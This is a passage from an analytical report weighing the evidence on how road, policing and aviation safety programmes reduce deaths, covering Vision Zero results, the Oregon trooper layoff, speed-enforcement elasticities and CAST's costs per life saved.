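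Rising incomes are harder to account for. Richer buyers might have demanded air bags without a standard, and education and changing habits may partly explain why people have become more willing to wear belts. Kahane counts every life saved by a fastened belt as saved by vehicle technology, whatever persuaded the person to fasten it. That is reasonable for measuring what belts do, but the total therefore includes the effects of state laws, policing and publicity.

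Simons and colleagues did not try to estimate what governments spent on campaigns to increase belt use. The omission hardly affects the average return, since even $1 billion a year from 1984 to 2019 would add only 3 or 4 percent to total costs. It matters far more for the return on the next dollar, because the largest jump in lives saved came from the belt laws of the mid-1980s, and the data do not include the cost of passing and enforcing them.

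Kahane also assumes that drivers would have behaved the same way in cars without the devices. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that drivers take more risks in safer cars and so offset the gains. The 42 percent for belts applies to the chance of dying once a crash has happened, so it cannot show whether belted drivers crash more often. If almost 50,000 car occupants had been dying every year, states might also have lowered speed limits or policed drunk driving more strictly, and some of the people the devices saved would have lived anyway.

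### Robertson's 5.8 million

Robertson (2018), in *Road death trend in the United States*, uses a very different calculation and estimates that preventive efforts averted 5.8 million road deaths from 1968 to 2015, almost ten times Kahane's total. Simons and colleagues' estimates are higher than Kahane's but imply about 700,000 lives saved over the same years, about an eighth of Robertson's figure.

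Robertson estimated how risk factors such as climate, the age of the population and the mix of vehicles were related to road deaths in 1961, before there were federal vehicle standards. He used that relationship to predict deaths in each later year as those factors changed, and counted the difference between predicted and actual deaths as the effect of prevention, rather than adding up the lives saved by each device.

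The estimates differ partly because Robertson's total includes drunk-driving laws, graduated licences for teenagers and better guardrails, all of which Kahane leaves out. It also includes any other safety improvement that his risk factors don't capture, such as better trauma care. Jensen (2018), in *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*, reports that Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought Robertson's estimate far too high because it relies on too many assumptions over too long a period.

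Kahane's figures provide a rough check on Robertson's total of 5.8 million. If car occupants had still been dying at the 1960 rate per mile in 2012, about 113,000 would have died that year instead of 21,696. The improvement since 1960, from all causes, therefore prevented about 91,000 occupant deaths in 2012. Robertson's total averages 121,000 deaths a year over 48 years, and Americans drove far less early in that period than in 2012. His figure also covers pedestrians and motorcyclists, which narrows the difference, but they would have to account for a great many deaths to close it. For his total to be right, risk per mile would probably have had to rise above its 1960 level without preventive efforts, and there is little reason to think it would have.

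Estimates of the fraction of a risk that safety measures can remove depend heavily on the method used. About 2.1 million people died on American roads from 1968 to 2015, so Robertson's estimate implies that prevention averted 73 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Kahane's estimate for occupants from 1960 to 2012 is 26 percent. It is lower partly because it includes the early years, when few cars had the devices, and it rises to 56 percent for 2012 alone. Kahane's method is more reliable for vehicle equipment, since each step starts from a measured effect. Robertson tried to count the effects of all prevention, and the result depends on a projection that nobody can test.

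Leonard Evans, another safety researcher, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the American record. According to Jensen, Evans argues that the United States fell far behind other countries because it concentrated on vehicle technology and neglected driver behaviour, especially speeding. International trends give him some support, since Canada cut its road death rate much faster than the United States did, even though people in the two countries drove broadly similar cars.

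## Vision Zero and Safe System countries before and after

Sweden took a different approach from the United States. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose goal is that nobody should die or suffer lasting injury on the roads. Evans wants drivers to behave better, whereas Vision Zero is based on the assumption that they will keep making mistakes. It makes the people who design and run the roads responsible for ensuring that those mistakes don't kill anyone.

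Claes Tingvall, who became the Swedish Road Administration's director of road safety in 1995, drew on workplace safety for Vision Zero, where he thought nobody would accept trading workers' lives for output. The Netherlands had launched a similar policy, Sustainable Safety, in 1992, and Norway adopted Vision Zero in 2001. Tingvall moved to Australia in 1998, and officials there called the idea the Safe System because the head of Victoria's road agency objected to the name Vision Zero, according to *Nullvisjonen og Safe System* (Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues, 2025). Safe System is now the general term for a policy of designing roads, speeds and vehicles so that ordinary mistakes do not kill.

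### Speeds a body can survive

A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 50 km/h it has nearly three times as much as at 30. Swedish planners based the speed limit for each type of crash a road allows on the force a human body can withstand. Nævestad and colleagues compare these limits with later crash research.

| Crash that can happen on the road | Limit proposed in Sweden | Later estimate |
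|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 30 km/h | About 5 percent of pedestrians die at 30 km/h |
| Car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h | Risk of death or serious injury reaches 10 percent at 71 km/h |
| Head-on crash between cars of equal mass | 70 km/h | Risk of death or serious injury reaches 10 percent at 53 km/h |

The pedestrian estimate combines 20 studies that disagree considerably, and the highest estimate among them for the risk of death at 30 km/h is about 20 percent. But drivers often brake before they hit someone, so most impacts on a street with a 30 km/h limit happen at lower speeds. The estimates for cars suggest that the planners were too strict about side impacts and too lenient about head-on crashes. To keep the risk of death or serious injury in a head-on crash below 10 percent, a country would need a limit of about 50 km/h on every rural road without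 a barrier, whereas Norway allows 80 km/h on most of these roads.

No country has applied even the original limits everywhere. Norwegian towns have a general limit of 50 km/h where Vision Zero would require 30. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, estimated in 2023 that full compliance with Safe System principles would cut Norway's road deaths by 50 to 70 percent. No country has tested this projection, but it implies that even the leading countries have applied only part of the policy.

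### Barriers and roundabouts

A government can make head-on crashes on a main road nearly impossible instead of lowering the speed limit. Sweden did this with 2+1 roads, which have two lanes in one direction and one in the other, separated by a flexible barrier. The extra lane switches sides every few kilometres so that drivers in both directions can overtake. Nævestad and colleagues report that these roads reduced deaths by more than 80 percent, while an early Swedish evaluation found that severe crashes fell by up to 50 percent. In Norway's latest accident model, which compares roads that are otherwise alike, the risk of death or serious injury is 66 percent lower on roads with a median barrier.

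Estimates for roundabouts also vary. Tingvall recalled seeing a study in 1995 in which a roundabout cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90 percent compared with an ordinary junction. Elvik combined many studies in 2017 and found that roundabouts reduced deaths by a little over 70 percent. Even the lower estimate is large compared with those for most vehicle equipment. A frontal air bag, for example, cuts a belted driver's risk of dying in a frontal collision by about a quarter.

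Road improvements cost more per life saved where fewer people were dying beforehand. The same barrier costs ten times as much per life saved on a road with a tenth as many deaths per kilometre. Norway still has roads and junctions it could convert, but Nævestad and colleagues call the remaining projects very expensive per death or serious injury avoided.

### Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway

*Safe system implementation in three African and three European countries* (Nævestad, Sam and colleagues, 2025) reports that road deaths fell by 73 percent in Norway, 63 percent in Sweden and 50 percent in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2020. In 2021 the three countries had 15, 21 and 34 road deaths per million inhabitants, respectively. The International Transport Forum's 2019 rate for the United States is equivalent to 110 per million.

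Sweden's road death rate had already fallen by 58 percent between 1975 and 1998, before Vision Zero could have had much effect. Canada's fell slightly further over the same years without such a policy. The World Resources Institute's *We Know How to Save Millions from Dying on the World’s Roads* credits the Swedish approach with a 55 percent fall between 1994 and 2015.

| Country | Earlier or long-run change | Change under the policy |
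|---|---|---|
| Sweden | −3.7% a year, 1975–1998 (deaths per person) | −3.7% a year, 1994–2015 (deaths per person); −4.8% a year, 2000–2020 (total deaths) |
| Netherlands | −3.2% a year over about 50 years (total deaths) | −3.4% a year, 2000–2020 (total deaths) |
| Norway | Falls interrupted by stagnation in the 1980s and 1990s | −6.3% a year, 2000–2020 (total deaths) |

If deaths would otherwise have kept falling at the pace set before Vision Zero, the Swedish figures show no effect of the policy for 1994 to 2015 but some effect for 2000 to 2020. At the earlier pace of 3.7 percent a year, deaths would have fallen by 53 percent from 2000 to 2020 instead of 63 percent, so Sweden had about a fifth fewer deaths in 2020 than the old trend would have given. Lower traffic in the pandemic widened that gap, and population growth narrowed it. The same comparison for the Netherlands shows almost no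 effect.

But without Vision Zero, deaths might not have kept falling at a steady percentage rate. Nævestad, Sam and colleagues describe the Safe System as a response to a slowdown in the decline in deaths and injuries. The measures that were cheapest and easiest to introduce, such as seat-belt laws, can produce most of their gains only once. American road deaths per person rose by 8 percent between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, so progress can stop even in a rich country that already has safe cars. If Swedish deaths would otherwise have levelled off in the late 1990s, Vision Zero caused most of the fall since then. The estimated effect of Vision Zero in Sweden therefore depends mainly on what would have happened without it, which national death counts cannot show.

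Norway has the strongest evidence of a change in trend. Elvik's group tracks deaths and serious injuries as a four-year average to smooth out chance variation. From 2000 this average fell for 22 years in a row, until 2023, whereas the longest unbroken fall before 2000 lasted 11 years. Norway also set numerical targets over this period. According to international research, deaths often fall faster after a country sets a target, although the effect tends to fade.

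The gains have not been equal across road users. Värnild, Larm and Tillgren (2019), in *Incidence of seriously injured road users in a Swedish region*, note that Sweden has used Vision Zero mainly to prevent deaths among car occupants. *Factors related to the increasing number of seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians* covers an urban region of Sweden where that number rose between 2003 and 2017. A modeller who uses national deaths as the only measure of risk would miss this.

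### Adopters against other countries

The World Resources Institute's *Sustainable and Safe* compared 53 countries and found that those with a Safe System approach had both the lowest death rates and the largest falls over twenty years. This is consistent with the approach working, but it could also be because the countries that adopted it had capable road agencies, public money and a long interest in safety, and would probably have done well anyway.

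The result also depends on which countries count as adopters. SWOV's *Safe System approach* (2022), a review from the Dutch road safety institute, warns that countries and cities that adopt "vision zero" don't always start from the Safe System idea. If researchers classify countries after seeing which ones followed through, they risk selecting the successes. One study in the Norwegian review attributes Australia's lower death rate (5.3 per 100,000 people, against 12.4 in the United States) to lower speed limits, better road design and stricter enforcement. But the gap may be much older than the policy, and other researchers found that the state of Victoria had only partly integrated the Safe System into how it manages roads.

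Few studies test the effects of these approaches. Nævestad and colleagues identified 106 studies of Vision Zero, Sustainable Safety and the Safe System, but only seven deal with achieved or possible reductions in deaths and serious injuries. Most of the others cover principles, implementation and obstacles.

Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, made the most direct attempt to answer that question for a whole country. They defined simple measures of the approach's main elements in Norway and used regression models to relate them to yearly deaths and serious injuries. They acknowledge that the models don't support a causal interpretation, but the patterns match the theory's predictions, and they consider it "highly likely" that the policy produced a larger improvement than Norway would otherwise have had.

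That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the design can support. Norway is a single country with no comparison group, and cars, incomes and medical care were improving while the policy was developing. In *Evidence-based and data-driven road safety management* (2015), Fred Wegman, a Dutch researcher who helped develop Sustainable Safety, and his colleagues wrote that they had a fair understanding of why roads in highly motorised countries had become safer, but no conclusive evidence.

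### American cities that pledged zero deaths

New York adopted Vision Zero in 2014, and by 2023 another 58 American cities had made similar commitments. Cities in one country share vehicle standards, fuel prices and national economic conditions, so comparing them is fairer than comparing countries.

Most American cities that adopted Vision Zero have missed their goals. Ferenchak's *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (2023) covers 18 early adopters from 2007 to 2019, and only two had a statistically significant fall in total deaths after their pledge. Schneider, Barbee and colleagues, in *Examining a Lost Decade for Traffic Safety in Large US Cities*, compared 17 of these adopters with the other 83 of the hundred largest American cities. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, traffic deaths per person rose by 15 percent in the adopters and by 40 percent elsewhere. The rate fell in only three adopters, by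 24 percent in New York, 9 percent in Boston and 3 percent in San Francisco, and only New York's fall was statistically significant. In Henderson, Nevada, which had made no early pledge, the rate fell by 41 percent, though the numbers were small, with deaths falling from 55 to 40 between the two five-year periods as the population grew.

The adopters were often denser or richer than the other cities, and denser and richer cities tend to have lower death rates. After Schneider and colleagues control for density, income and the number of car commuters, the death rate rises by 2.0 per 100,000 people in the adopters and 3.2 in the others. If the pledges had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. This is weak evidence that the pledges helped. With so few adopters, the test could easily miss a useful effect, so it doesn't show that the pledges did nothing.

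The best study with a control group is of New York City. Dragan's *Major Traffic Safety Reform and Road Traffic Injuries* uses insurance claims from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to compare the change in traffic injuries among the city's enrollees after 2014 with the change in nearby counties. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both places equally, such as better cars. Injuries fell by about 25 percent relative to the nearby counties, hospital admissions by about 20 percent and traumatic brain injuries by about 30 percent.

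These estimates cover injuries among low-income residents, not deaths in the whole city. They would also be wrong if something besides Vision Zero changed in the city but not in its suburbs, such as the growth of bike sharing or ride-hailing. The gain appears to have vanished during the pandemic, which Dragan suggests may be because the police issued fewer tickets. If so, maintaining the gain requires continuous spending on enforcement, unlike the effect of a concrete barrier.

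Some of New York's measures worked much better than others. New York City Council's *Evaluating the Impact of Vision Zero Interventions on Pedestrian Casualties in NYC* examined nine types of measure at junctions the city treated between 2015 and 2021, using at least two years of data before and after each treatment. Pedestrian casualties fell by 27 percent where the city slowed turning traffic with wedges or raised centre lines, and by 21 percent in 20 mph neighbourhood zones. Signals that give pedestrians a head start over cars were associated with a 13 percent fall. Other common treatments had no significant effect citywide.

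New York chose its slow zones partly by their crash records. Places that have just had an unusually bad run tend to improve anyway, so the 21 percent may include some return to the average. Still, the measures that physically slow traffic did best, as the theory behind Vision Zero predicts. New York's default limit is 25 miles an hour (40 km/h), a third higher than the Swedish planners proposed for streets where cars can hit pedestrians.

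Advocates often say that the cities where Vision Zero failed never seriously tried it. Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing, Vision Zero Is Working* (2025) complains that too many places make a commitment and write a plan but don't act on it. That is probably true of many cities, but the argument is circular if the only evidence that a city didn't try is that its deaths rose. CityLab (2019) lists causes outside mayors' control, including cheap petrol, heavier SUVs and states that weakened their traffic laws. A city without power over vehicle design or state law can apply only part of a Safe System, even if it is sincerely committed.

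Pedestrian deaths in New York fell by 29 percent over a period when they rose by 67 percent nationally, according to an analysis by the advocacy group Transportation Alternatives reported in Streetsblog USA's *Five Things to Learn from NYC's Decade of Vision Zero* (2024). According to Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network in Route Fifty's *A decade in, pedestrian deaths dip under Vision Zero* (2024), New York's programme did best in its early years, and its gains shrank after a change of mayor and the pandemic. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths nationwide for 2025.

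### Helsinki's year without a death

Helsinki recently went a full year without a traffic death. Boston, which has about as many people and is among the safest large American cities, averaged 21 road deaths a year in 2018–2022.

A single year with no road deaths may involve luck. A city that can expect two deaths a year has about a one-in-seven chance of having none in a given year, and roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one such year in a decade. The German inspection company DEKRA found 1,274 cities in 26 countries with at least one year without road deaths. In many of them, according to Streetsblog SF's *Why So Many Dangerous, Car-Dominated Cities Have ‘Achieved’ Vision Zero* (2024), the streets are so hostile that few people walk or cycle, so few of the people most at risk are exposed to traffic.

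Luck can't fully explain Helsinki's year without a traffic death. If the city's underlying average were 21 deaths a year, a year with none would be practically impossible, and even with an average of three the chance would be only 5 percent. The city's own account, in Transport for London's *Vision Zero case study Helsinki*, emphasises lower speed limits, 60 fixed speed cameras on streets with limits of 40 km/h or more, and physical measures to slow traffic on streets with limits of 30 km/h or less. But Motor1's *This City Went a Year Without a Traffic Death* reports that safety had been improving for years, and that no pedestrians died in 2019 either. Without a comparison city, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the speed measures.

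### Results and the amount spent

Almost nothing in this literature compares the fall in deaths with the money spent, partly for reasons of principle. Tingvall objected to cost-benefit analyses that weighed lives against travel time, and Nævestad, Sam and colleagues write that under the Safe System there is no "optimisation problem" to solve. Nævestad and colleagues also found a practical obstacle, surprisingly poor historical statistics on which measures Norway had carried out, when and on what scale. For New York, the American Public Health Association reports $90.8 million in Medicaid savings over the first five years but does not compare this with the cost of the programme.

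Of these countries, the Netherlands comes closest to having an estimated return on safety spending. An evaluation of its Sustainable Safety programme for 1998 to 2007 found 30 percent fewer deaths and benefits four times as high as the costs. If prevented deaths were the only benefit counted, the cost per life saved would be a quarter of the value the evaluation used for a life. If the benefits also included prevented injuries, the cost per life saved would be higher. But a 30 percent fall over ten years is about 3.5 percent a year, close to the long-run Dutch trend, so the benefit-cost ratio depends heavily on how many deaths were expected without the programme. The ratio is also an average over the whole programme, so it doesn't show the return on additional spending.

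The only evidence on the marginal return is an index that Elvik built from historical records of ten Norwegian safety measures. When he plotted it against deaths and serious injuries, the curve flattened as the index rose, and Nævestad and colleagues conclude that the marginal cost of preventing a death or serious injury has increased. The index tracks how widely Norway used the measures, not what they cost. It also rose over time, so the curve includes the effects of safer cars and other improvements over the same years.

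Elvik's curve would flatten even if every step in the index cut deaths and serious injuries by the same 10 percent, because each cut would start from a smaller total. It would look much the same if the percentage slowly fell, so its shape is weak evidence of whether each further effort removes a smaller percentage of the remaining risk. A modeller needs that percentage to estimate how far spending can lower a different risk.

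## What happened when enforcement, inspection or ownership changed

Elvik's index of Norwegian safety measures rose alongside other improvements in road safety, which makes their effects hard to separate. A better estimate would use an abrupt change in safety effort made for reasons unrelated to accidents. Such changes are rare because governments usually put more effort where the danger is greatest. For example, there are more traffic police and more drunk drivers on New Year's Eve, but the police don't cause the drinking (Conversable Economist, *Highway Patrol Traffic Enforcement*, 2014).

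Aviation and nuclear power have also had abrupt changes. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and some American power companies sold their reactors to independent owners. Either change could weaken safety if a company under pressure to make a profit spent less on maintenance or training. But neither changed safety effort by a known amount, so even a clear rise in accidents would not establish a dose-response relationship. The worldwide fall in death risk per boarding can't show whether American airlines would have improved faster under the old rules. Road policing is easier to study because the numbers of officers and tickets are known before and after a change.

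### Oregon lays off a third of its troopers

In 1997 Oregon's voters sharply limited property taxes, and the state's finances suffered. After a ballot measure to raise more revenue failed in 2003, the state laid off 117 of its 354 full-time roadway troopers. *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (DeAngelo and Hansen, 2014) uses the layoff to estimate how policing affects road deaths. The paper puts the cut at 35 percent. Only the budget forced it, so it was not a response to a change in how dangerous the roads were.

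After the layoff, Oregon troopers wrote 25 percent fewer tickets for speeding and reckless driving, and automatic counters showed that drivers were going faster. DeAngelo and Hansen compared Oregon with its neighbours and with a "synthetic" Oregon, a weighted average of Idaho, Washington, Nevada and West Virginia, whose earlier records resembled Oregon's. Both comparisons showed similar effects.

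The estimate depends on which states are used for comparison, however. Highway deaths rose by 12 to 14 percent relative to Washington and Idaho but by only 5 to 6 percent relative to the rest of the country, according to the State of Oregon's *The Effect of Police Enforcement on Roadway Safety*. In dry weather, when drivers can speed more easily, deaths rose by 19 to 26 percent relative to the two neighbours. The state's summary probably follows an earlier draft, since one of its other figures differs slightly from the published one.

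DeAngelo and Hansen calculate that $309,000 of spending on state police prevents one highway death. This marginal cost is far below the average cost per life saved by car safety equipment. If the rise in deaths was less than half their estimate, the cost per life would more than double but still be well under a tenth of the current value of a statistical life (VSL). The figure excludes the time drivers lose by slowing down and the benefit of preventing injuries.

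The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one event in one state. In a state with 500 road deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the annual count by 4 or 5 percent, about as much as the smaller estimate. Several years of monthly data reduce that problem, but some other change could still have made Oregon's roads more dangerous than its neighbours' after 2003.

### How speed affects deaths

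Only a small change in speed is needed to explain the Oregon result. The power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson based on the laws of physics, relates the number of deaths to the average speed of traffic:

deaths after = deaths before × (new speed ÷ old speed)ⁿ

Nilsson proposed an exponent of 4 for fatal accidents and 2 for accidents with any injury. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) combined recent studies of changes to speed limits or their enforcement. It left out studies of speed humps because a hump changes the road as well as the speed. Its best estimates of the exponent are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents.

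Suppose traffic on a road averages 80 km/h and 100 people a year die there. If the average falls by 5 percent, to 76 km/h, the model predicts 100 × 0.95^5.5, or about 75 deaths, and about 18 percent fewer injury accidents. A 1 percent rise in average speed would increase deaths by 5.6 percent. If the missing troopers affected only speed, Oregon's drivers would have had to speed up by just 1 percent to produce the smaller estimate and by a little over 2 percent to produce the larger one.

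The exponent of 5.5 is the elasticity of deaths with respect to speed, so a modeller can't use it as the return on safety spending. The effect of policing on deaths is the response of speed to policing multiplied by the response of deaths to speed. On the smaller Oregon estimate, cutting troopers by 1 percent raised speeds by roughly 0.02 percent, which, multiplied by 5.5, gives a rise in deaths of about 0.12 percent. This effect is substantial despite the small change in speed because deaths are so sensitive to speed.

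Elvik and colleagues had only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury accidents. Earlier reviews had several hundred, at least for injury accidents. Some of the estimates for deaths are very high, which may mean that researchers are less likely to publish results showing little effect. Removing the seven highest hardly changes the average, because they are also the least precise. Elvik's previous review, in 2013, found an exponent of only about 2.1 for injury accidents. He and his colleagues suggest one possible reason for the difference: modern brakes and stability control let a driver avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, which would make speed matter more than it used to.

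An exponential model fits the same data about as well as the power model. In it, the effect depends on how many kilometres per hour drivers slow down, not on the percentage. For a cut from 95 to 85 km/h, the power model with an exponent of 5.5 predicts 46 percent fewer deaths and the exponential model predicts 55 percent fewer. The studies of roads with initial speeds close to 95 km/h, taken alone, imply 34 percent fewer. For a cut from 90 to 60 km/h, both models predict about 90 percent fewer deaths. For a cut from 30 to 20 km/h, which is below the speeds in the data, the power model predicts 89 percent fewer deaths and the exponential model predicts 55 percent fewer.

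### Elvik's enforcement curves

Estimating a curve that relates accidents to enforcement requires data from several levels of enforcement, and Oregon provides only one change. Elvik (2011), in *Developing an accident modification function for speed enforcement*, used 13 studies that each measured accidents at four to eight levels of enforcement. He first fitted a separate curve to each study, but many were highly implausible, probably because of outliers and chance. He then pooled the data from 11 of the studies, merged 63 data points into 15, and fitted a curve to those. Two versions fit almost equally well, and both imply that doubling speed enforcement reduces injury accidents by 20 percent, according to the European Road Safety Observatory's *Speed Enforcement* (2018).

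Elvik judged the results by whether they fit a curve shape he had decided beforehand was plausible. This is reasonable with such noisy data, but it means the shape of the pooled curve is partly an assumption. The studies also lack Oregon's main advantage, a change in enforcement forced by the budget. Police respond to speeding just as drivers respond to police, so the amount of enforcement partly depends on how people drive. *Speed enforcement in Norway* (2015) uses game theory to address this problem.

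Elvik's institute later estimated a much smaller effect for Norway. The Institute of Transport Economics' *The Potential for Reducing the Number of Killed or Seriously Injured* (2020) uses a model to estimate that doubling speed enforcement by police officers would reduce deaths by 6.5 percent and slight injuries by 4.7 percent. The same model implies that if every vehicle had a device that made speeding impossible, deaths would fall by 16 percent and slight injuries by 6 percent. These estimates are hard to reconcile with a 20 percent fall in injury accidents from only doubling the number of police checks.

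Part of the difference probably comes from where the studies took place. Enforcement works best when police concentrate on roads and times with a lot of speeding, and a nationwide figure includes many roads where few people speed. Patrols can also do more than reduce speed, because officers who stop a speeding driver notice drunkenness and unfastened belts. The Norwegian figure is safer for a national estimate, though it depends on how Norwegians drive and may be too low for a country with more speeding.

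How police use their hours also matters. In Queensland, Australia, a programme that scheduled patrols at random across a wide network reduced fatal accidents by 31 percent on the roads it covered, with estimated benefits 55 times the costs. The European Road Safety Observatory contrasts this with criticism of ordinary patrols as sporadic, expensive and ineffective. An elasticity based on the number of officers combines the effect of extra police with the effect of how well their commanders use them.

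### Elasticities compared

The table converts these results into elasticities of risk, calculated with logarithms.

| What changed | Change in effort | Change in risk | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon troopers, compared with the rest of the US | −35% | Deaths +5 to 6% | 0.11–0.14 |
| Oregon troopers, compared with Washington and Idaho | −35% | Deaths +12 to 14% | 0.26–0.30 |
| Speed enforcement, Elvik's pooled curve | +100% | Injury accidents −20% | 0.32 |
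| Speed enforcement by officers, Norway (model) | +100% | Deaths −6.5% | 0.10 |
| Random breath tests, Norway (model) | +100% | Drunk-driver crashes −8.5% | 0.13 |
| Fixed fines, Norway (model) | +50% | Deaths −1.4% | 0.03 |
| Share of Norwegian traffic passing speed cameras | +92% | Deaths and serious injuries −3% | 0.05 |
| Share of Norwegian traffic under average-speed cameras | +900% | Deaths and serious injuries −4% | 0.02 |
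| Cost of safety equipment in new American cars, 1990–2010 | +149% | Risk of death in a car −38% | 0.46–0.53 |

The Oregon elasticity is about 0.2 on the smaller estimate and 0.4 on the larger one when measured against the 25 percent fall in tickets instead of the 35 percent fall in troopers. The figure for breath tests applies only to crashes involving drunk drivers. Alcohol plays a part in about 20 percent of Norwegian road deaths, so the elasticity of all road deaths with respect to breath tests is nearer 0.02.

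The two camera rows are calculated as if the newly covered roads were as dangerous as the average national or county road. Authorities prefer to put cameras on dangerous roads, so the true effects are probably larger. The Norwegian institute assumes that either kind of camera prevents 49 percent of deaths and serious injuries where it operates, one of the largest effects in road safety. The elasticities are still tiny because, as with the invented country's $10 million budget, the starting level is low. Ordinary speed cameras affected only 7.3 percent of traffic on these roads, and average-speed cameras, which time drivers between two points, affected 0.9 percent.

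Most rows also cover a single kind of effort. If a government raised spending on police, road building, vehicles and ambulances by 1 percent each, the total fall in risk would be roughly the sum of their elasticities. An elasticity for troopers therefore understates the return on a whole safety budget. The figure for car equipment covers a broader set of measures, which is one reason it is higher. It also includes lives saved by increased seat belt use, and no natural experiment supports it.

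### Where the curves flatten

As in the invented road example, returns can diminish steeply while the elasticity stays constant. Suppose 100 officers patrol a district that has 100 injury accidents a year, and each doubling of the force reduces accidents by 20 percent, as on Elvik's curve. The first 100 extra officers prevent 20 accidents a year. The next 200 prevent 16, or eight per hundred officers, and the 400 after that prevent 13, or about three per hundred. Each doubling takes two and a half times as many extra officers per accident prevented as the one before.

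Even this curve is too optimistic for very large increases in enforcement. If each doubling of speed enforcement reduced Norwegian deaths by 6.5 percent, a sixfold increase would reduce them by 16 percent, as much as perfect compliance with speed limits would. Enforcement can't prevent more deaths than that by reducing speeding, so the elasticity has to fall towards zero before enforcement reaches six times its current level. Belt use is closer to its limit, since 97.2 percent of Norwegian car occupants already wear seat belts and doubling enforcement would raise this only to 98.2 percent.

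*Association between increase in fixed penalties and road safety outcomes*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that traffic violations fell when fines rose by up to about 100 percent, but larger increases brought no reduction. Only nine studies measured violations and four measured accidents, and they differed in many respects, so it is uncertain where this limit lies.

The curve may also be flat when there is little policing. According to a review by TRL, the British transport research organisation, extra policing in theory has no noticeable effect until drivers become aware of it, after which accidents fall until policing reaches saturation. Oregon doesn't seem to have started on this flat part, because removing troopers would then have made little difference.

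Current enforcement is certainly light. *Risk of apprehension for traffic law violations* (Elvik, 2024) estimates that Norwegian drivers have between 1 and 60 chances in a million of being caught for each kilometre they drive while breaking a traffic law, depending on the offence. Someone who drives 10,000 km a year while breaking one of these laws could expect to be caught between once a century and once every 20 months. All the evidence on police numbers comes from similarly low levels of enforcement.

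Actual changes in enforcement have also been modest. Between 1972 and 2017, the number of traffic tickets per million vehicle-kilometres in Norway was never more than 83 percent above its lowest level, so there are no national data on the effect of a tenfold increase. The Norwegian institute once treated a tenfold increase in enforcement as the maximum, but it now considers that unrealistic and uses a doubling instead.

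DeAngelo and Hansen extrapolate from their results to estimate that Oregon would have had 2,167 fewer road deaths from 1979 to 2005 if it had kept as many state police as in 1979, and 5,031 fewer if the force had also grown in line with traffic. The second scenario requires a force 4.6 times its actual size in 2005. The layoff cut the force by a third, so its effects give some support to the first estimate but very little to the second.

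Using the layoff to predict the effect of hiring also assumes that the effect is the same in both directions. Drivers might notice quickly that patrols have disappeared but take years to believe they are back. *A comparative analysis of accident modification functions for traffic law enforcement* (Elvik, 2023) concludes that none of the available curves covers both increases and decreases in enforcement. It proposes building one by comparing places where enforcement changed with places where it did not.

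## Industry safety programmes in aviation and nuclear power

Some safety programmes cover a whole national industry, which leaves researchers no airline or power plant outside the programme to compare with those in it. The evidence on them consists of case histories of what the industry did, what it spent and what happened to accidents afterwards. The two best-known American examples are the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), formed in 1997, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), formed in 1979. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI companies from such programmes.

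### How CAST chose its measures

American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997 that killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) with airlines, manufacturers and unions to pursue this target. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

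CAST depended on the work of accident investigators. It began with crashes in which the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground, using ten well-documented investigation reports from several countries. For each crash, a team of specialists wrote out the sequence of events and marked every point where someone did the wrong thing or failed to act, including some that were not in the official report. They then listed 106 measures that might have prevented these problems. Later teams listed 192 for accidents during approach and landing and 292 for loss of control in flight.

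A second team dropped measures that would cost too much, take too long, need a lengthy change in regulations or meet public resistance. By 2008 the specialists had proposed more than 900 measures and CAST had adopted 70, according to CAST's own slides.

A third group decided which measures to fund first. It scored each past accident for severity and estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of that accident. Suppose there were only two accidents, with scores of 10 and 5, and a new warning device would have cut the risk of the first by 40 percent and of the second by 20 percent. The device would remove 4 points from the first and 1 from the second, which is a third of the total of 15.

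These scores are expert judgments, and they probably overstate how well the measures work. A measure that specialists devise while studying a particular crash will look effective against that crash, but the next crash may happen differently.

### What CAST cost and what it achieved

By this method, CAST estimated that its programme had cut the risk of death by 73 percent by the end of the government's 2007 financial year. It estimated the cost to government and industry at $540 million over 13 years. It also estimated that accidents had been costing airlines an average of $90 per flight and that the programme would reduce this to $32, a saving of more than $670 million a year.

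CAST's slides list 1,585 deaths on American airlines from 1987 to 1996. Excluding the 292 due to sabotage and hijacking, which CAST leaves out of its risk estimates, there were about 129 deaths a year. If the programme prevented 73 percent of these, it saved 94 lives a year at an annual cost of about $42 million, or roughly $440,000 per life. Even if it was responsible for only a third of that reduction, the cost was $1.3 million per life, about the same as for car safety equipment.

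That figure is an average, and CAST kept it low by rejecting proposals that, according to Matthews, would have imposed prohibitive costs for little additional safety. By CAST's own scoring, the next dollar would therefore have bought much less safety than the average dollar did. A modeller also cannot calculate an elasticity from the $540 million, because it came on top of existing airline safety spending, which CAST did not estimate.

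The 73 percent comes from a model, but the accident record also improved. CAST's slides show an 82 percent fall in the fatal accident rate of American airlines between 1996 and 2007, using five-year averages. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives an 83 percent fall in the risk of death from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes a fall of this size to CAST's measures, but the FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

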